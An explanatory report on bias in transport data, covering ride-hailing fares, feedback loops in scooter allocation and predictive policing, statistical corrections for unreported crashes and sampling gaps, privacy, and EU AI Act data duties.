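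A district with slower traffic can have a higher cost per mile but a lower cost per hour than a faster one, even when every rider pays the same rates. At $1 per mile plus 20 cents per minute, a trip at 10 miles an hour costs $2.20 per mile and $22 per hour. At 30 miles an hour, it costs $1.40 per mile and $42 per hour, so the two studies may not conflict.

A better test would compare each fare with what a time-and-distance formula predicts. Slee (2024) did this for Chicago's community areas in *Some questions about Uber's "upfront" pricing*. In June 2024, the clearest mark-ups were for trips from a few central areas and the two airports, not from poor neighbourhoods in general. Fares also typically differed from the formula by much less before 2021 (about $3.60 a trip) than afterwards ($8.50), so time and distance explained fares better in the period that Pandey and Caliskan studied. These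 findings make trip type a more likely cause of their result than a surcharge on poor neighbourhoods. But Slee did not compare areas by race or income, and fares in 2024 do not show how companies priced trips in 2019.

### How scarcity preserves a gap

A decision based on a prediction can also change the data that the next prediction uses. Suppose two districts each have demand for 60 scooter trips a day. The operator starts with 70 per cent of its scooters in district A and 30 per cent in district B, and each scooter can make one trip a day. Every week, the operator moves the scooters to match each district's share of the previous week's trips. As with the buses earlier, recorded trips in each district equal the smaller of demand and supply.

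| Total scooters | B's daily trips, week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Eventually | Final split of scooters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 70/30 |
| 100 | 30 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 37.3 | 40 | 60/40 |
| 120 | 36 | 45 | 51.4 | 55.4 | 60 | 50/50 |

With 60 scooters, A gets 42 and B gets 18. People use all of them, so the trips are also split 70/30 and the operator sees no reason to change the split. With 100, A starts with 70 scooters but only 60 trips, so its share of trips is smaller than its share of scooters and the operator moves some to B. The operator stops when A has 60 scooters, because none are then idle. With 120, there are enough scooters for everyone, and the operator eventually divides them equally.

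The gap persists when scooters are scarce because, when every scooter is in use, trip records show only the operator's last allocation and contain no information about demand. In this example, the original split lasts indefinitely with any fleet of up to about 85 scooters.

The gap persists here but does not grow. It would grow if each scooter in A made more trips than each scooter in B, for instance because riders in A took shorter trips. If that difference were 10 per cent and both districts had too few scooters, the ratio of A's scooters to B's would rise by 10 per cent every week, and a 70/30 split would become 86/14 after ten weeks. The gap could also grow if poor service reduced demand in B.

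### Runaway feedback in policing

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that a similar process can eventually send nearly every patrol to one area. They modelled software that sends police to places with many recorded crimes. Their model uses an urn containing red balls for one area and black balls for another. Each day, a randomly drawn ball determines where a single officer goes. The ball is then returned, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

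If crime is equally common in both areas, the shares of red and black balls settle at a random level that depends on the starting mix, rather than reliably reaching half each. If a visit has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in one area and 11 per cent in the other, the system eventually sends the officer almost exclusively to the second. More visits produce more records, which lead to more visits, so a small difference in crime produces a growing difference in visits.

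The researchers also simulated two areas of Oakland, using past police records and estimates of drug use. The estimates implied that 56.7 per cent of patrols should go to the first area, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported, which do not depend on where police patrol, reduced the error but did not remove it. The error disappeared when the researchers discarded some of the crimes that officers discovered, and more of those from the area that police visited more often. However, the simulation assumed that officers and residents recorded crime at its true rate in both areas.

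Like crimes that officers discover themselves, traffic tickets are recorded only where an officer is present. If police used tickets to decide where to patrol, the extra patrols would produce extra tickets, which would seem to confirm the decision. Minority drivers are ticketed more than other drivers travelling at the same speed, so the effect would be stronger where they drive most. Severe crash data are less prone to this feedback loop because ambulance services and hospitals record those crashes whether or not police are nearby.

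San Francisco's police now prioritize locations on the high-injury network, which is based on data that includes hospital records but not tickets. More police on those streets could still create a feedback loop if officers then record more of the crashes there. Hospital records would limit this effect, but a city that uses only police reports lacks that check.

### Whether anyone has observed these loops

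No transport study appears to have observed a complete self-reinforcing loop in the field, where a biased prediction changes service and that change makes later predictions more biased. Pandey and Caliskan mention such a loop in ride-hailing only as a possibility, and Ensign and colleagues studied one in policing using mathematics and simulation.

Field evidence supports one step in this process, that higher prices reduce recorded trips. In January 2020, Chicago raised its tax on ride-hailing trips from $0.72 to $3.00 for daytime trips to or from downtown and to $1.25 for other trips. *Taxing Ride-sharing* (Leccese, 2024) compared weekday trips shortly before and after the change. Depending on the destination, prices rose by $0.91 to $2.44 for trips from mostly Black areas and by $0.72 to $2.06 for trips from mostly white areas. Trips fell only in mostly Black and Hispanic areas. A model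 trained on the later records would forecast less demand in those areas. But the price rise came from a tax, not a prediction, and the study does not show whether companies then sent fewer drivers.

There is some evidence from San Francisco of a loop that corrects itself. Several streets on the 2022 network were no longer on the 2024 network after the city redesigned them. SFMTA reports 52 per cent fewer collisions on part of Townsend Street and 64 per cent fewer injury collisions on part of California Street in the first year. These figures may overstate the benefit, because the agency gives no comparison with similar unchanged streets, and streets chosen for their high injury counts often improve by chance. The 2022 network was also based partly on three years of pre-pandemic data, while the 2024 network used none. This kind of correction does not help streets that are left off the network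 because of missing records.

Chicago's trip records show no sign of a runaway loop against its poorer southern areas. According to Dang and colleagues, the Far Southwest Side's share of pick-ups rose from 1.3 per cent in 2019 to 2.0 per cent in 2023, while the centre's fell from 30.5 to 27.4 per cent. A runaway loop would have lowered the Far Southwest Side's share and raised the centre's, though the decline in office work downtown could have hidden a weaker loop. Researchers would need the companies' forecasts, the positions of free drivers and the unanswered requests to detect a weaker loop, and the city publishes none of these.

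## Correcting biased transport data

Each of the main corrections treats one kind of bias, and each rests on an assumption that the biased data cannot confirm.

| Remedy | Bias it treats | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by group | Sampling | Within each group, people in the data travel like those missing from it |
| Time-of-day weights | Sampling | One correction fits every place of the same type |
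| Modelling severity and reporting together | Measurement | The true severity curve has the assumed shape |
| Combining reports with inspections | Measurement | Inspections are accurate and do not depend on who complains |
| Measuring access or need instead of trips | Societal | The new measure captures what people need |
| Altering the data | Societal | The publisher has removed the right link |

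The table leaves out fairness penalties, which change how a model trains but not its data, and fairness-guided sampling, which collects new data instead of correcting existing data.

### Reweighting by group

Reweighting gives each person a weight that depends on how under-represented their group is:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the dataset

In the earlier example of a phone panel, poorer people made up 30 per cent of the city but only 12.5 per cent of the panel, so each gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.125 = 2.4. Richer people get 0.7 / 0.875 = 0.8. If 60 per cent of the poorer people and 20 per cent of the richer ones ride the bus, the weighted estimate is

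0.125 × 2.4 × 60 + 0.875 × 0.8 × 20 = 32 per cent

which is the true figure.

The correction fails if the panel's poorer members ride less than other poorer people, for instance because those with newer phones are more likely to own a car. The second column of the table shows the result if only 40 per cent of the panel's poorer members ride.

| | Panel's poorer members are typical | Panel's poorer members ride less |
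|---|---|---|
| Unweighted estimate | 25% | 22.5% |
| Weighted estimate | 32% | 26% |
| True share of bus riders | 32% | 32% |

The weighted panel matches the census on income in both cases, so the match does not show whether the estimate is right. Fong and Shaw found a real example in Minneapolis–St Paul, where households with fewer cars were more likely to respond, even among households of the same size and type.

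Weighting by car ownership as well as income would help, but phone data rarely include car ownership. Adding variables also divides people into smaller groups, so a few unusual travellers can get large weights. If the data include nobody from a group, the formula divides by zero. Models of phone-data bias also transferred poorly between cities, so weights from another city may not suit an agency's own data.

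### Correcting for time of day

Phone location data covers some hours of the day better than others. An app may log locations only while someone is using it, and a phone may stop logging when its battery is low or its owner is indoors. *Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys* (Sanchez, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) proposes weights based on the American Time Use Survey, in which people list everything they did in a day.

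The researchers compared traces from 1.8 million devices in 11 US cities with the answers of 2,502 survey respondents from the same cities. They calculated a separate weight for each hour, each of four income groups and each of three types of place (restaurants and cafés, grocery shops, and gyms):

weight = share of the group's time spent there in the survey / same share in the phone data

For example, if a group spends 10 per cent of the hour after noon in restaurants and cafés according to the survey, but 5 per cent according to the phone data, the weight is 2. Every minute that the group's phones record there in that hour counts double.

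Sanchez and colleagues tested how the weights affect an index of income segregation. The index is 0 if all four income groups spend equal time at a place and 1 if only one group goes there. On average, the weights changed it by 0.003 for restaurants and cafés, 0.008 for grocery shops and 0.02 for gyms. The changes at individual places were often larger, at least 0.05 for 43 per cent of places and at least 0.1 for 11 per cent. The correction therefore has little effect on a city average but can matter for a single place, particularly at quiet times of day.

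A large change is not necessarily an improvement, because each weight describes a type of place and may not suit a particular one. For example, if each income group spends 100 minutes at a café and phones record all of it, the café's index is correctly 0. Giving the richest group a weight of 2 and the others 1 raises the index to 0.2. Something similar may have happened at one Boston restaurant or café, where the index rose from 0.55 to 0.73 because the weights boosted a group that was already well represented. The study has no true figures for individual places, so it can't show whether the corrected ones are more accurate.

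The survey sample is also small. Sanchez and colleagues used the same 2,502 people for every city, and at least one income group had no reported gym visits in some hours. The income groups do not quite match, because the researchers classed phone users by neighbourhood income and survey respondents by family income. The comparison covered only 6 am to 11 pm and left out visits longer than four hours, so it would not correct the records of the hospital cleaner's night shifts.

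### Modelling unrecorded crashes

Reweighting can work when the chance that a record is missing depends on something the analyst knows, such as income. But minor crashes are missing because they are minor, and nobody knows how severe each missing crash was. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

Morando, who works for the car-safety company Autoliv, multiplies a curve for the severity of all crashes by a curve for the chance of recording them:

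recorded crashes at severity x ∝ λe^(−λx) × 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/σ))

x is the change in a car's speed during the crash. The first part is the exponential severity curve described earlier, where λ sets how quickly crashes become rarer as x grows. The second part is the S-shaped reporting curve, which passes one half at x = μ, and σ sets how gradually it rises. The computer searches for the values of λ, μ and σ that best match the recorded crashes.

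Morando fitted the model to 572 vehicles from a US federal crash sample, which represent about 1.2 million vehicles in damage-only rear-end crashes in 2022. The estimates were 0.12 for λ and 12.2 km/h for μ. With those values, 77 per cent of crashes involve a speed change below 12.2 km/h (1 − e^(−0.12 × 12.2)), and the database misses most of these crashes. The model adds about 3.8 million vehicles to the original 1.2 million, so about 77 per cent of the total are missing from the database.

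Police recorded some of the vehicles that Morando describes as unreported. The federal sample includes a crash only if at least one vehicle was towed away. Police recorded 2.2 million vehicles in damage-only rear-end crashes that year, so if the model's total of 5 million is right, about 56 per cent were missing from police records.

A different severity curve would give a very different result. If crashes were equally common at every speed change below 12.2 km/h, instead of becoming more common towards zero, only about 59 per cent would be missing from the database.

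Even with the right curve, the estimate can be imprecise. In a simulation with 250 recorded crashes, where the assumptions were true by design, plausible estimates of the number missing ranged from 229 to 1,111, or 48 to 82 per cent of all crashes. (The paper's figures of 18 to 52 per cent are the shares recorded.) The published margins of error for the real data are far narrower, probably because the calculation treats 572 weighted vehicles as 1.2 million separate observations. Morando advises caution until someone has validated the 77 per cent figure.

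### Combining inspections with residents' reports

Balachandar and colleagues added a second source, city inspections, to 9.6 million reports from New York residents. This raised the correlation between predicted and later ratings from 0.10 to 0.53.

The model makes two linked predictions. The first is the rating an inspector would give a neighbourhood for a certain type of problem, such as damaged streets. The second is the chance that residents report that problem in a given week:

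P(report) = logistic(α × rating + θ × neighbourhood traits)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model learns α, the effect of actual conditions on reporting, and θ, the effect of traits such as income and density. How it learns them depends on the available ratings.

- If inspectors have rated the neighbourhood, the model uses their rating. Comparing places in similar condition then shows how reporting varies with their residents' traits.
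- If inspectors have rated the same type of problem only in other neighbourhoods, the model uses its own predicted rating and the values of α and θ learned elsewhere.
- If inspectors never rate that type of problem, the model uses the average α and θ from the types they do rate.

The last rule applies to 134 of the 139 types of problem. Using it means assuming, for example, that people report noise and rats in similar ways, and the city has no inspections that could test this.

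Most of the improvement came from the inspections. When the researchers withheld many of the ratings, reports helped to estimate the missing ones for rats. For the other four inspected types, including street conditions, reports were almost unrelated to ratings (a correlation of 0.1 or less) and added very little. A city might therefore learn more about damaged streets from extra inspections than from millions of extra reports.

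To keep the rat inspections independent of complaints, the researchers used only those that appeared to be part of scheduled block-by-block sweeps. Ratings from visits prompted by complaints would cluster where people complain most.

### The need for an independent measurement

To correct sampling or measurement bias, an analyst needs information that does not share the bias. Reweighting uses a census, the time-of-day weights use a survey, and capture-recapture uses a second list of injured people. Morando's model instead uses an assumption about severity, so its estimate is hard to trust until someone checks it against other data.

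The second source can be small if it is a fair sample. For instance, police might record 60 injured pedestrians in each of two districts. An analyst takes 100 injured pedestrians from each district's hospital records and finds 60 of them in police files in the first district and 40 in the second. Dividing the police counts by these reporting rates gives 60 / 0.6 = 100 injured pedestrians in the first district and 60 / 0.4 = 150 in the second.

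With 100 patients per district, each reporting rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The true totals are plausibly 86 to 119 in the first district and 121 to 197 in the second. These ranges are wide, but they show that the second district has more injuries, which ten more years of police records could not show. The calculation assumes that police record the sampled patients at the same rate as other injured pedestrians, so it would fail if the hospital treated only the worst injuries.

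### Measuring access or need instead of trips

A second data source cannot correct societal bias, but a planner can choose a different target, such as the number of jobs people could reach. If residents of a district can reach 10,000 jobs within 20 minutes by bus and another 20,000 in 50 minutes, they have access to 10,000 jobs under a 45-minute limit. An express bus that cut the longer journey to 40 minutes would raise this to 30,000.

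With a 60-minute limit, the express bus would appear to add nothing. Because the result depends on the limit, many tools give distant destinations less weight instead of relying only on a sharp cut-off.

The National Academies' *Emerging Practices and Innovations That Hold Promise* (2025), a chapter of their equity report, describes agencies that already use such measures. Since 2016, Virginia has scored transport projects partly by how many more jobs they would let people reach. It scores the gain for disadvantaged people separately. California's transport department compares the jobs people can reach by public transport with those they can reach by car.

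Access measures usually count only travel time, so they can overstate access for people who cannot afford the fare, who are afraid to travel, or who use a wheelchair on a street without a usable pavement. They also describe areas, so a district's average may not apply to every group living there.

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about their transport needs. The Transportation Security Index, developed at the University of Michigan, includes questions such as how often in the past 30 days someone skipped a trip because of a transport problem. The short version has six questions, each scored 0 for "never", 1 for "sometimes" or 2 for "often". A total of 6 or more means moderate or high insecurity. Because it includes questions about missed trips, the index captures some suppressed demand.

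A survey using the longer version found that 25 per cent of people in the US had some transport insecurity and 8 per cent had moderate or high insecurity. In Minnesota's 2024 survey, the moderate or high share was between 27 and 36 per cent for Black, Asian and Indigenous groups, compared with 5 per cent for non-Hispanic white people. But the Minnesota sample only allows comparisons between the Twin Cities area and the rest of the state, so a planner could not use it to choose a bus route. The index also does not show why people have transport insecurity, and the best solution might be to move a clinic closer instead of adding a bus. As with any survey, the results can miss people who do not respond.

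### Altering the data

Rodriguez, Salimi and colleagues (2018), in *MobilityMirror*, proposed changing the records before anyone trains a model on them. The publisher names two variables whose link it wants to remove and others to hold fixed. In Seattle's data on dockless bikes, the researchers removed the link between the bike company and the rider's gender, among trips with the same start, end, time of day and helmet use. Within each such set of trips, the new count is

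new count = company's trips × gender's trips / all trips

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, original | 90 | 10 |
| Company B, original | 30 | 70 |
| Company A, adjusted | 60 | 40 |
| Company B, adjusted | 60 | 40 |

In this example, each company still has 100 trips, and men still made 120 of the trips and women 80, but the two companies now have the same mix of trips by men and women.

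In most tests on real bike and taxi data, the adjusted records differed from the originals no more than a random resample would. On one measure, though, the adjusted bike data had a distance of 0.15 from the original, compared with about 0.085 for a resample. This led the researchers to discover that an import error had left only one company with proper gender data. The method had treated the error as a difference between the companies' riders and removed it.

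These tests measure how close the adjusted data are to the original, not whether a model trained on them would be fairer. The adjustment also leaves the number of trips between each pair of neighbourhoods almost unchanged, so it does not correct for suppressed demand.

A serious objection is that choosing which link to remove is a value judgement, and someone who receives the adjusted table cannot tell that it was made or that the companies ever had different riders. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that a company could use the method to hide its business strategy, or to hide the link between its service and neighbourhood demographics while it negotiates subsidies. A city might then be unable to check whether the company serves poorer neighbourhoods.

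Defenders of the method can reply that unaltered data are not neutral either. An operator who trains a model on past trips has chosen to treat past service as a guide to future need, often without saying so. This is a good reason to choose deliberately, but not to hide the choice. A publisher can largely meet the objection by stating which link it removed and giving auditors access to the original records. Changing the target or the decision rule is easier to defend because anyone can see and dispute the choice, such as a fixed bonus for bike stations in poorer areas.

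### Flagging thinly observed places

A model's uncertainty estimates can help a city decide where to collect more data. *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment* estimates the risk of fatal crashes from satellite images. It produces two numbers, α and β, instead of a single risk estimate. Together they define a range of possible risks with an average of α / (α + β). If α is 2 and β is 8, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.12. If α is 20 and β is 80, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 0.04, so the estimate is more certain.

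On images from Texas, the model identified 53 per cent of recorded crash locations, compared with 45 per cent for the best earlier model. Its predicted probabilities were also somewhat closer to the observed rates.

However, its uncertainty does not measure how well a place has been observed. For locations without a recorded fatal crash, the model is trained to predict low risk with near certainty. For crash locations, the target certainty depends on how much of the image the model is given and how close that part is to the crash. Neither target depends on the number of records. This does little harm with fatal crashes, because police record nearly all of them, but a model trained the same way on minor injuries would learn to predict low risk with near certainty on streets with missing records.

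A more direct approach is to flag places that have few observations, or where a reasonable correction changes the estimate a lot. Sanchez and colleagues suggest using their weights partly to identify the second kind of place. Neither criterion would flag a district with many records but a low reporting rate.

### Group labels and privacy

Reweighting by ethnicity or auditing a model for racial gaps requires knowing people's ethnicity or race, which most transport datasets do not record. Adding this information makes the data more sensitive, especially alongside location traces. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research showing that four points from a person's trace are enough to identify most people.

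Publishers can protect individuals by adding random noise to the counts, but this distorts small groups' data most. An error of 10 trips hardly affects a count of 1,000 but is larger than a count of 8. The Seattle bike data had more than 2.5 million possible combinations of traits, many of them with no trips. The researchers' privacy method adds noise and drops combinations with counts below a threshold, which can remove real but rare trips. A higher threshold could delete the groups that an auditor most needs to examine.

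Analysts can infer labels from people's home areas instead of collecting them, as the Texas phone audit did, but they then cannot detect gaps between people who live in the same area.

European law now lets more organisations use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The EU's AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems do so in exceptional cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate, and the organisation must secure the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. An operator that retrains its model every month might therefore have to collect the sensitive data again for each new audit.

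### Data duties under the EU AI Act

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also look for and correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. The data quality requirement mainly addresses sampling and measurement bias. Accurate records of an unequal bus service could meet it but might still contain bias that the provider has to correct.

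These duties apply to AI "safety components" used to manage and operate road traffic. In its draft examples, the European Commission includes a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, but excludes a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly changing anything and software that predicts when infrastructure needs maintenance. The 2026 amendment also excludes systems the provider intends solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience.

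Models that forecast bus demand or set fares would therefore probably fall outside this category. A model that ranks dangerous streets is harder to classify, because it is meant to prevent injuries but only advises the people who choose the repairs. The exclusion of the traffic-flow platform suggests that this model would fall outside too. The European Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

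The duties for road-traffic systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, so providers still had no finished standard for judging whether their traffic data are representative enough.
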